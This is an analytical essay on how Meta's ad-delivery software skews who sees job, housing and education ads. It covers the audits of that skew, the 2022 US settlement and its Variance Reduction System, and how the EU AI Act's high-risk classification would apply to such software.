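Before the 2019 study came out, Facebook claimed that the US housing department, which was suing it, had "no evidence" that its ad delivery played a role in discrimination. Its answers to the later studies were more careful. In 2021 a spokesman told MIT Technology Review that the system tries to show people "ads they will be most interested in", that the company understood the researchers' concerns, and that it had teams working on fairness. Meta's reply to Global Witness in 2023 was mostly about targeting: "We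 do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender." This was true of the ads in question but irrelevant, because Global Witness had not targeted them by sex.

The appeal to people's interests is a better argument. Ali and colleagues accepted that it may be reasonable if an ad for country albums reaches an 80 per cent white audience and an ad for hip-hop albums reaches one that is 13 per cent white. They objected to applying the same logic to jobs and housing. Someone can pick up a newspaper that advertisers don't use to reach people like them and read its job ads, but a Facebook user cannot find out that the software has predicted they would not want to work at a lumber yard.

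Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on both the 2019 and 2021 studies, told The Intercept that past clicks might well explain the skew. She thought that if Facebook relied on them when an advertiser had asked for a broad audience, it might be overriding that request to serve Facebook's own long-term interest. She had noticed no change in how ad delivery worked between the two studies. Sapiezynski proposed that Facebook turn off algorithmic targeting for housing, job and loan ads while it worked on a permanent fix.

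### What later audits tested again

Meta did change its software for American housing ads in January 2023, and for job and credit ads later that year. The American figures from 2019 and 2021 therefore describe an earlier system. (The corrective system reduces differences between groups but raises the advertiser's cost per person reached, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025).)

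The correction did not cover education ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), by the same researchers as the 2021 study, tested them by pairing for-profit colleges with public ones that were about as easy to get into and also offered online degrees. Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14 per cent at public ones. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the researchers targeted both ads in each pair at audiences of North Carolina voters that were half Black and half white, and repeated every test with the regions swapped.

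When the ads used neutral pictures, such as a campus or a logo, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The researchers also used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which more often showed Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones. The gaps grew, in one case from 7 to 11 percentage points. A further test covered three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The ad for one of them reached an audience that was 52 per cent Black, compared with 44 per cent for the public university's ad that ran beside it.

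The harm here would come from seeing too many ads. Studies have found that students at for-profit colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. These colleges have long aimed their marketing at minorities, so Facebook's software may have learned to do the same from past advertising. The experiment cannot fully separate this effect from Black users' greater familiarity with particular colleges, although choosing colleges with no ties to North Carolina reduced the problem.

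Voter records include race in only a few states, so auditors elsewhere have to guess it, typically from names and addresses. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, the same team worked out how wrong guesses hide skew. Suppose 54 per cent of one ad's viewers and 50 per cent of another's are Black, and the auditor mislabels one in five Black viewers and one in five of the others. The auditor will count 52.4 per cent and 50 per cent, so a gap of 4 points looks like 2.4. If each ad reached 1,500 people, the team's usual test would need a gap of about 3 points, so it would detect the true gap but miss the measured one.

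The team proposed estimating the error rates on people whose race is known and using them to correct the results. In simulations, the adjusted test found skews that the ordinary one missed. They used simulated ads because nobody can set the true skew of a real platform in advance, and buying real ads for every case would have cost too much.

The finding that an ad's content can skew its audience by sex now has the most support. Besides the tests already described, the research group AlgorithmWatch reproduced it with European users in 2020. Skew by race has been carefully retested on education ads, with the regions swapped. The test with transparent pictures has had less follow-up, since neither Imana's team nor Global Witness repeated it. The LinkedIn result still depends on nine small runs because the 2024 audit covered only Meta.

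### Between seeing an ad and getting the job

These experiments show that a platform's delivery changes who sees an ad. They show less precisely how much the audience changes and which part of the software is responsible. The side-by-side comparison of two ads was designed to cancel out anything that affects both alike, including the higher price of reaching women. If two job ads each reached an audience that was 60 per cent male because women cost more to reach, the comparison would show no skew. Lambrecht and Tucker measured this kind of price effect. A regulator who wanted to measure a delivery system's whole contribution would need both kinds of study.

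The experiment with transparent pictures does not show whether the software's classification of images is used to calculate the predicted click rate, the quality score or something else. Finding out would require access to the system itself.

None of these experiments recorded who applied for a job, whom the employer hired or who rented a flat, so they also do not show whether seeing fewer of these ads harmed anyone. A woman who missed the mechanic ad on Facebook could have found the same vacancy on Indeed, in which case the skew may not have harmed her. Many skewed ads over many years could plausibly affect who works where, but these studies did not measure that.

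Click counts can hide unequal ad delivery. In the science-careers test, men received 28 per cent more impressions than women, yet men clicked 3,570 times and women 3,507, so a regulator who looked only at clicks would find almost no gap. If Facebook had shown the ad to women as often as to men, and the extra viewers had clicked at the same rate, women would have clicked about 4,480 times, nearly a thousand more than they did.

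Platforms could measure such losses by delivering a random share of job ads without optimisation. Ali and colleagues suggested random delivery as a possible remedy, and it would also provide the missing baseline. To measure the effect on applications and hiring, platforms would also need records from employers.

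## What happened when a measured effect became a legal target

Through a case against Facebook, American regulators have already made the company reduce delivery skew in housing ads to within a numerical limit on how far an ad's audience may differ from the people eligible to see it.

### From the targeting menu to the delivery software

The early complaints were about ad targeting. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. In 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, and reduced the targeting options it offered advertisers. Since December of that year, according to Meta's developer guide *Special Ad Categories*, businesses advertising housing, jobs or credit in the United States have had to label those ads. Advertisers cannot target labelled ads by sex, age or postcode, and must include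 everyone within at least 15 miles of any place they pick.

These limits did not apply to the auction, and they did not remove all the bias from targeting. Facebook still offered housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience, which took a group such as an advertiser's existing customers and found users who resembled them. Sapiezynski and colleagues audited the tool and found that its results were still demographically biased after the settlement.

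Also in 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. The charge covered the targeting menu, the lookalike tool and ad delivery. Facebook chose to have it heard in federal court, so the case went to the Department of Justice (RTTNews, *Meta, US Dept. Of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*).

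The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes two claims: that Meta intentionally built software that relied on traits such as race and sex (intentional discrimination), and that the software's results treated groups differently (disparate impact). Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, gave up Special Ad Audience for housing ads, and promised a new system to reduce the skew in who saw them. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the delivery software had broken the law.

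The government could still go to trial if it found the new system inadequate. On 9 January 2023 the two sides told the court that they had agreed on numerical targets, which put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's software, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), starts with the advertiser's label. The settlement text that the Department of Justice (2022) filed with the court counts ads to sell or rent a home as housing ads, along with ads for mortgages, home insurance and appraisals. Meta also looks for unlabelled ads that belong in the category.

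VRS then determines whom the ad should reach. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has been shown any ad on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. Meta samples this audience, normally about 6,000 users, and counts the ad impressions that men and women in the sample received from all advertisers. If men received 60 per cent of those impressions, the "eligible ratio" for men is 60 per cent. Someone who uses Facebook all day therefore counts for more than someone who visits once a week.

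VRS takes users' sex from their profiles and leaves out people who do not state it. Meta does not record race, so it estimates it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses census data to calculate how likely a person is to belong to each group, given their surname and postcode. A person counts as a member of a group if that probability exceeds 50 per cent. VRS distinguishes African American, Hispanic, white and other users, and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can use them to identify an individual.

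Once enough people have seen the ad, VRS compares its impressions with the eligible ratio:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of the gap between a group's share of eligible impressions and its share of the ad's impressions

Variance here means half the sum of the gaps between each sex's share of the people online and its share of the ad's viewers, not the variance used in statistics. For the warehouse ad, men made up 60 per cent of the people online and 75 per cent of the viewers, so the variance would be ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, or 15 per cent. That equals the ad system's causal contribution when the baseline is random delivery to the people online, so the settlement wrote something close to a causal measure into a legal duty.

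VRS makes the correction in the auction, multiplying the advertiser's bid by a number above or below one before the platform adds up the ad's total value. In the auction with rival bids of $9 for men and $12 for women, the warehouse ad was worth $12 for men and $10 for women. A multiplier of 1.21 would win the auction for women, and a multiplier of 0.7 would lose it for men. A machine-learning module chooses whether to raise or lower the bid by predicting which would bring the audience closer to the target. It receives only a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figure, not the user's sex or race. VRS repeats the measurement and the adjustment for as long as the ad runs. Advertisers see neither the multiplier nor its effect on what they pay.

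### The targets and the reviewer

The settlement sets a minimum for "coverage", the share of housing ads whose variance is at or below 10 per cent, and another for the share at or below 5 per cent. It does not require every ad to match its eligible audience. Under the joint letter to the court, the Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), these minimums rose in three steps during 2023.

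Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and that the Justice Department accepted, checked the results every four months. The next table gives its findings for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, taken from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its later reports of the same title from March and October 2024.

| Ads with variance of | First target | Result, Jan–Apr 2023 | Final target | Result, Sep–Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
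|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less, by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less, by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less, by race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less, by race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions, and Guidehouse verified compliance in its two other reports. The results kept improving after the targets stopped rising. Even so, in the summer of 2024 nearly a third of the larger ads had a variance by race above 5 per cent, which the settlement allowed.

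Guidehouse recalculated Meta's coverage figures and found a difference of 0.0 per cent every time. This offers limited reassurance, because both calculations began with the same totals, which Meta supplied. Guidehouse did not buy test ads or inspect individual records.

It did test the method on invented users and ads. Meta processed this data thirty times with the privacy noise, and Guidehouse processed it without. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0 to 6.7 per cent and cut the share of ads with a variance at or below 5 per cent from 54.2 to 32.9 per cent. One ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent across the runs, though its audience had not changed. On average the noise made Meta's results look worse than they were, which counts in Meta's favour, but it also made the measured variance of any single ad unreliable.

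In late 2023 a software fault left some samples of the eligible audience too small. Only about 90 per cent of samples contained at least three-quarters of the users Meta had requested. Guidehouse estimated that the fault could not have turned a failure into a pass, although Meta had beaten one of the targets for race by only 1.2 points for ads with at least 300 impressions.

Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, gives a favourable account of VRS in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, presenting it as a way to make the people who see an ad resemble the people who could have seen it. He reports that Meta extended VRS to American job and credit ads in October 2023 and planned to bring it to Canadian housing and job ads that month, neither of which the settlement required.

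### What a passing score allows

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, by Imana, Korolova and two colleagues, argues that a platform can meet these targets without giving anyone more access to housing. The argument is easiest to follow with the warehouse ad. Suppose that the ad first reaches 7,500 men and 2,500 women, once each, and that men make up 60 per cent of the eligible audience. Three different corrections bring its variance to zero:

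| Correction | Men reached | Women reached | Impressions | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 15% |
| Show it to fewer men | 3,750 | 2,500 | 6,250 | 0% |
| Show it to the same women twice | 7,500 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 0% |
| Show it to more women | 7,500 | 5,000 | 12,500 | 0% |

Only the last correction helps women who had missed the ad. Showing it to fewer men is what researchers call levelling down, where the group that did well loses and nobody gains. Showing it twice to the same women can satisfy the settlement because it counts impressions, not people. In the researchers' extreme example, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance by sex. Repetition is a realistic worry because the women who saw the science-careers ad in Lambrecht and Tucker's field test tended to see it more often than the men did.

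Coverage also has a weakness, because an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as an ad with a million. The final targets let 19 per cent of the larger ads exceed the 10 per cent limit for race, and a platform could use that allowance for its biggest ads. The researchers estimated how much this might matter using about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public archive, with 1.3 billion impressions in all. A random 19 per cent of those ads would account for about 250 million impressions, but the largest 19 per cent account for 1.03 billion, or 79 per cent of the total.

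This calculation shows what the settlement permits, but nobody has shown that Meta did it. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence that it did not. In the summer of 2024, 85.5 per cent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10 per cent limit for race, compared with 83.8 per cent of all ads with at least 300. But the reports do not give separate figures for the very largest ads, where the gap in the rules would matter most.

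*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the American advocacy group Upturn, is not independent confirmation, because it draws on the same research and received comments from two of the researchers. Its own objections are that VRS covers only sex and race, leaving out disability, national origin and every other protected trait, and that it measures the two separately. If an eligible audience were evenly split by both sex and race, an ad shown only to equal numbers of white women and Black men would score zero on each measure, even though no Black woman had seen it.

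Ebadolahi also wants targets that do not depend on earlier ad delivery. The eligible ratio depends on earlier delivery because it weights people by the ads they have already been shown. If the platform has been showing women fewer ads of every kind, women will also have a smaller share of the baseline.

### Tests with real ads

To measure what VRS does in practice, Imana's team ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad and once without a label. Because Meta may reject real housing ads that lack the label, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They expected delivery of the hair ad to skew towards Black women and delivery of the golf ad towards white men. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a $20 budget, and the audiences came from North Carolina voter lists and were balanced by race and sex. Six ads, three audiences and separate runs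 for race and sex made 36 pairs.

VRS reduced variance. Variance by race was above 10 per cent for all 18 unlabelled ads and below 10 per cent for all 18 labelled ads, 15 of which were below 5 per cent. Variance by sex needed little correction, because it was already below 5 per cent for 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads.

Meta does not publish the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it from the average audience of the labelled ads. The labelled ads therefore look close to the target partly because the target was estimated from them. The raw audiences are better evidence. The hair ad's audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the label and 43 to 44 per cent Black with it.

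Labelled ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the price of reaching a thousand people rose by 12 per cent. Both groups saw the hair ad less in four of six comparisons, which is levelling down. The two copies in each pair went to different people so that they would not bid against each other, but this means competition from other advertisers may have differed between the copies. Repeating each pair on three audiences makes this less likely to explain an average over 36 pairs.

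One would expect some extra cost when one group is more expensive to reach. At the rival bids in the earlier auction, $90 would buy 10,000 impressions if only men saw the ad, and about 8,570 if men and women saw it equally.

The researchers tested whether VRS charged more than it had to. They split the $20 into four $5 budgets, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the total result with that of one $20 ad under VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower price per person. A looser balance between groups cannot explain this, because at fixed prices, reaching more people in one group would mean reaching fewer in another.

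Splitting the budget is an incomplete remedy. The researchers acknowledge that equal spending does not guarantee equal audiences. Few advertisers know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them. A platform that ran a separate campaign for each race might then face the charge of intentional classification that the Justice Department brought in 2022.

When the team labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55 to 60 per cent Black, much closer to the unlabelled ad than to the housing version, and its variance stayed above 10 per cent. This evidence comes from one ad tested on three audiences, but Meta describes VRS as the same system for housing, job and credit ads, and Meta had a legal target to meet only for housing. The warehouse ad, as a job ad, would have got the weaker correction.

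### After June 2026

Meta's duty to meet the targets was due to end on 27 June 2026. As of its last update in November 2025, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* showed no filings after January 2023, so nobody had by then asked the court to shorten or extend the term. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether VRS would continue afterwards, and it is unclear whether the system still runs.

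The public record had become sparse well before that. The Department of Justice's official case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, lists five reviewer reports, the last of which Guidehouse revised in December 2024. Meta's developer guide, updated in May 2026, describes the targeting limits in detail without mentioning VRS. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded in September that Meta's help page still covered labelled housing, job and financial ads. So the older limits on targeting seem to have remained after the settlement ended, but that isn't evidence about delivery. Anyone with a small budget could find out more by repeating the paired test, with and without the housing label.

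If VRS still runs, Meta can now loosen it for housing ads without breaching the settlement. The weak results for job and credit ads suggest that a voluntary version might not do much.

### Writing an effect into a rule

The settlement regulated an effect, but the rule applied when an advertiser declared a purpose. The delivery software has no purpose connected with housing, though individual ads do, and VRS relies on the advertiser to say so. Imana's team could therefore bring a hair product under the housing rule by choosing a label. A regulator drawing up tiers could likewise attach duties to the platform's effect on particular kinds of ad, without first deciding whether the whole ad system is high-risk. Those duties would cover only the kinds of ad on the regulator's list. VRS did not cover for-profit colleges' ads, and Facebook went on showing them disproportionately to Black users after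 VRS had started.

Who benefits depends on the choice of metric. Imana's team recommends counting people instead of impressions, setting coverage separately for large and small advertisers, and requiring that total impressions not fall. Under those rules, only the last correction in the warehouse table would pass. The rules would also require a decision about who pays, which the settlement left to Meta. If an employer's budget stays at $90 and women cost more to reach, the platform can keep total impressions from falling only by charging less than the auction price for some of them.

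## How the EU's intended-purpose test classifies the ad system

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties of the platform that delivered the warehouse ad would depend on its software's risk tier, which is determined by Article 6 and a list of uses in Annex III. The Act sets no numerical limit on skew like the one in the American settlement.

The European Commission's draft guidelines give the fullest reading of these provisions. They were published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for final guidelines, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. That version does not seem to have appeared yet, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers news up to 24 November, does not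 report it. The wording may therefore change. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but regulators are likely to start from them.

### A test borrowed from product law

Article 6 classifies two kinds of AI system as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems whose use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. Software that delivers ads is not part of a regulated product, so only Annex III can make it high-risk. To qualify, it must have one of the specific uses listed under an area, because the European Commission treats those lists as exhaustive.

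Both routes depend on intended purpose, an idea that EU lawmakers took from product-safety law. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's intended purpose by the manufacturer's label, instructions and sales material, and the device's risk class depends on that purpose. The AI Act's definition closely follows the regulation's wording.

In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the Court of Justice considered whether equipment that records electrical signals from the brain was a medical device. A competitor complained that BioSemi had not certified its equipment as one, and BioSemi replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The Court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Two identical machines can therefore fall under different rules if one maker sells to hospitals and the other to psychology laboratories.

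The intended-purpose test suits a machine whose dangers depend mostly on how people use it, because the maker can limit those uses through instructions. It suits ad delivery less well, because the skew in the warehouse ad's audience came from past clicks and rival bids, which no instruction to employers would have changed.

The European Union's 2026 amendment of the Act, Regulation 2026/1744, tied the product route more closely to purpose. A "safety component" is now a part whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But the definition also covers any part whose failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. This second part of the definition is a causal test, since a regulator has to work out what would happen if the part failed. Annex III has no equivalent clause, and this one would not cover the ad system anyway, because the delivery software skews audiences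 when it is working as designed.

### Which ads count as job ads

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission explains in its draft that ad placement belongs there because it determines who learns of a vacancy and who feels encouraged to apply. In its view, recruitment starts before any formal procedure, and it cites *Feryn* (2008) in support. In that case, a director of a Belgian door company had said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants, and the Court of Justice found discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward.

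One of the draft's examples is close to the warehouse case. A system on a social network analyses users' browsing and characteristics. Advertisers supply criteria such as age or education, and the system "identifies and prioritises potential audiences". The Commission classifies it as high-risk, with no exemption possible.

The platform would probably struggle to argue that the ad was not "targeted", even though the warehouse employer supplied almost no criteria. The Commission describes targeted job ads as those "algorithmically tailored to reach certain groups of individuals", and the delivery software tailors the audience even when the employer does not.

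Some ads about work fall outside the use. The Commission defines a job ad as a sign that an employer is looking to fill a concrete vacancy. This excludes employer branding, such as an ad that presents a company as a good place to work, even if software optimises who sees it. By that definition, the ad in Lambrecht and Tucker's field test, which offered information about science careers, was probably not a job ad, so their finding that it reached more men than women would not have counted towards any system's classification.

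The European Commission also excludes personalisation that follows directly from objective requirements of the job. If a warehouse needs a driver with a forklift licence, software may show the ad only to people who hold one. The requirement must be necessary for doing the work, not just something the employer prefers. A prediction that someone will click is not a job requirement, so this exclusion does not apply to the delivery software.

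The last exclusion is for contextual placement, where the software chooses a website by its content and every visitor can see the ad. Suppose the employer's ad ran on a football site whose visitors were 80 per cent men. Its audience would probably be about 80 per cent male, compared with 75 per cent under the delivery software, yet the placement system would not be high-risk. The Commission's reason is that nobody who visits the site is shut out, just as anyone can pick up a newspaper and see its ads. The exclusion therefore depends on access to the ad, regardless of who ends up seeing it.

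### Exemptions, and a test of effects

A provider whose system is on the list can still escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if the system meets one of four conditions. The ad software meets none of them:

| Condition | Example in the draft | The ad software |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade level | Predicts each person's response, which goes beyond sorting |
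| Improving finished human work | Flagging errors in a completed document | Replaces the employer's choice of every adult with a much smaller audience |
| Detecting patterns in past human decisions | Finding inconsistencies in officials' past eligibility checks | Has no earlier human decision about each viewer to check |
| Preparing for a human assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Decides who sees the ad, with no human assessment afterwards |

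Like the CV screener, the ad system cannot use the exemptions because it profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as people's interests or behaviour, which delivery software does when it predicts clicks. The law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions may be narrower than many providers expect.

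Measured harm does not affect the classification. The European Commission states that "there is no separate or independent assessment" of whether a system poses a risk beyond the four conditions. A platform therefore cannot leave the tier by proving that its job ads reach men and women equally. LinkedIn's ads showed little sign of skew in the 2021 audit, but its software would be classified the same way as Facebook's if both profile people to place job ads.

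For job ads, however, the Commission adds a test that refers to effects. A system that places targeted job ads should count as high-risk, even without profiling, if it has a real influence on people's chances of finding work or "can lead to a risk of discrimination". If a platform stopped predicting clicks for job ads and sold each space to the highest bidder, the ads could still go mostly to men, because women would still cost more to reach. The platform's software would probably be high-risk under this test if it counted as AI and its ads as targeted.

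It is unclear how the test fits with the rest of the draft. If Article 6(3) allows no risk assessment beyond its four conditions, a system that places job ads without profiling should be high-risk unless it meets one of them, regardless of its effect on access to jobs. The Commission may have meant only to explain why such systems will rarely meet the conditions. If it meant to add a requirement, a provider could use the test to avoid high-risk classification by showing that its software made little difference to who heard about jobs.

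The test differs greatly from the measurements that researchers made, because the words "can lead to" require only that discrimination be possible. A regulator would not need an experiment or a baseline, and the draft does not specify how large a difference between groups would matter. Almost any software that selects people could lead to a risk of discrimination, so the test might cover nearly everything except the contextual placement that the Commission has already excluded.

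### Software that delivers every kind of ad

All of this assumes that the platform intends its software for job ads. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a listed use, so the effects test would not bring in a system intended for something else. A platform that uses the same software to advertise shoes, holidays and warehouse jobs could say that the software's purpose is to find people who will respond to an ad, whatever the ad is about.

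The definition of intended purpose counts against this argument because it includes the provider's sales material and statements. A platform that publishes advice to employers on filling vacancies has described job ads as a use of its product. Meta would find it especially hard to claim ignorance, since it makes American employers label their job ads and changed its delivery software to correct who sees them.

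Advertising a job is also not a misuse of the ad system. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses the provider did not intend but could have expected. An employer who buys a job ad through the platform's ordinary menu is using the product as the platform invites customers to. The European Commission also regards a broadly presented system as intended for high-risk uses that its provider has not consistently excluded, though this rule matters most for general-purpose AI. If regulators accept this reading, a platform that welcomes job ads has a high-risk delivery system. No court has ruled on the question, and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

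If the delivery software is one system, the platform would have to meet the high-risk requirements for all of it, even though it mostly delivers ads for products such as shoes. The platform would then have a strong reason to separate the job ads. It could place them by context, which would take them outside the high-risk list, or give them their own optimiser, so that only that optimiser would be high-risk.

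The European Commission treats linked systems as a single system when they are configured for a listed use and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. So a platform could not lower the tier of its job-ad service by declaring the click predictor and the auction to be separate products. This approach partly addresses the problem Dwork and Ilvento raised, that fair components can form an unfair whole. It does not cover rival advertisers, whose bids also shape the audience but are not part of the platform's system.

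The duties may also fall on a different company. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. A recruitment agency that built a job-ad tool on a general ad system could be in this position. The original provider would normally have to supply documents, disclose known flaws and give technical access for testing. But under the EU's amended version of the article, it has no such obligation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, which would leave the agency responsible for software it could not inspect.

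### The same software and an ad for a flat

Suppose the next ad in the auction is for a flat to rent. Point 5 of Annex III, on essential services, lists four uses: deciding who qualifies for public benefits and services, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and handling emergency calls. The Act counts housing assistance among the public benefits, so software that judges applications for it is high-risk. The list does not include software that decides who sees an ad for a private flat.

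Job ads are in fact the only commercial ads that Annex III mentions by name:

| Ad | Closest use in Annex III | Does it cover delivery of the ad? |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vacancy | Recruitment and selection (4a) | Yes, if targeted |
| Flat to rent | Public benefits and services (5a) | No |
| Personal loan | Assessing creditworthiness (5b) | No |
| University course | Deciding access or admission to education (3a) | Probably not |

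If the platform ran separate services for job ads and housing ads on the same code, the job service would be high-risk and the housing service would be in the lowest tier. Yet the experiments on Facebook found racial differences in the audiences of both kinds of ad. The American settlement instead set targets for housing ads but not for job ads.

The tier matters because the Act's duties to look for bias depend on it. The provider of a high-risk system has to examine its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where the system's output affects its later input. Ad delivery has this kind of feedback, as the uncorrected low prediction for women showed.

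The provider of the housing service has no such duty. In 2026 the European Union added Article 4a, which allows providers of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. But the extension "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. The declared purpose therefore determines whether the platform must investigate the effects that might have justified a higher tier.

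### Adding a use to the list

Evidence of harm can still lead the Commission to add a use to Annex III. Article 7 lets it do this by delegated act, which does not need a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend this by another three.

The Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of the eight areas and its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. There is a good case that housing ads meet both conditions. One area in Annex III covers essential private and public services, and Recital 58 of the Act gives housing as an example of an essential service. To assess the risk, the Commission could compare housing ads with job ads, which are already on the list and are delivered by the same kind of software.

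Article 7 also lists the criteria the Commission must weigh. They start with intended purpose but include harm that has already occurred, as shown by reports or documented allegations, and whether a system affects one group disproportionately. The others are how far people depend on the result, how easily it can be reversed, and whether existing EU law gives them a remedy. The housing case is weaker on these criteria because the best-known experiments on housing ads tested an American system in 2019, while the European tests used job ads. Filling that gap would require buying housing ads in several European countries and comparing their audiences, and sorting those audiences by ethnicity would be difficult without anything like North Carolina's voter records.

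EU product law offers a precedent for moving a product into a higher risk class. In 2005 the EU put artificial hips, knees and shoulders into its strictest class of medical device, after small changes to trusted designs had led to early failures. The new rule applied to every artificial hip, even those that had worked well. An addition to Annex III would work in the same way. The Commission would probably have to write something like "systems intended to place targeted housing advertisements", and later systems would be classified by that purpose, whatever effects their ads had.

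Article 112 requires the Commission to consider each year whether the list needs amending and to send its findings to the Parliament and the Council, but it does not require the Commission to add anything. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to widen the eight areas or create new ones. Either change would take new legislation. For example, if researchers found that ad software was steering gambling ads towards people in debt, the Commission could not use Article 7 to add gambling ads to the list, because they do not belong to any existing area.

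The Commission may also remove a use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It can change the four exemptions if it has concrete and reliable evidence. All these powers apply to whole categories of system, so a single platform with a clean record would not benefit unless its whole category had become safe.

### Reclassifying one system

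Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products, evaluates an individual system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider wrongly claimed an exemption. It checks the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to make the system comply with the requirements. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules can also be fined.

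An experiment that showed a skewed audience could help start such a case. If a provider had registered its job-ad software as merely preparatory, evidence that the software left most women out of the audience would suggest that it was making the selection itself. But the evidence would have to bear on one of the conditions, and it could not add a new use to the list, so the same evidence about housing ads would have no effect under Article 80.

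As written, the procedure also covers only providers that accept that their system is on the list but claim an exemption. They must document their reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. A platform that denies its ad software is on the list has nothing to register, so an authority would first have to find out that there was something to dispute. In 2026 the EU also dropped the summary of a provider's reasons from the registration. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public can no longer expect to find a summary of it in the database.

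Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had sole responsibility for enforcement on AI built into very large online platforms, a category that includes Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. It can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how it works. It could therefore find out how the software uses its classification of an image, which the experiments with transparent pictures left open. A national authority that suspects an infringement can send the AI Office a reasoned request describing the negative effects, and the office must say within four months whether it will act.

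Article 79 lets authorities investigate any AI system that presents a risk to fundamental rights, even one in a low tier. They then check whether the system complies with the duties that the Act places on it, so they would have almost nothing to check for the housing service, which has few such duties.

### When the duties begin

The European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026 and published it in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, just before the rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August. The regulation postponed that start to 2 December 2027 and gave AI in regulated products an extra year, until 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said they made the changes because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. They left Annex III and Articles 7, 80 and 112 unchanged, so Annex III still omits housing ads.

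The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) The delivery software behind most of the experiments in Europe and America was in use long before December 2027, so a platform could argue that its job ads remain outside the rules until it significantly redesigns the software.

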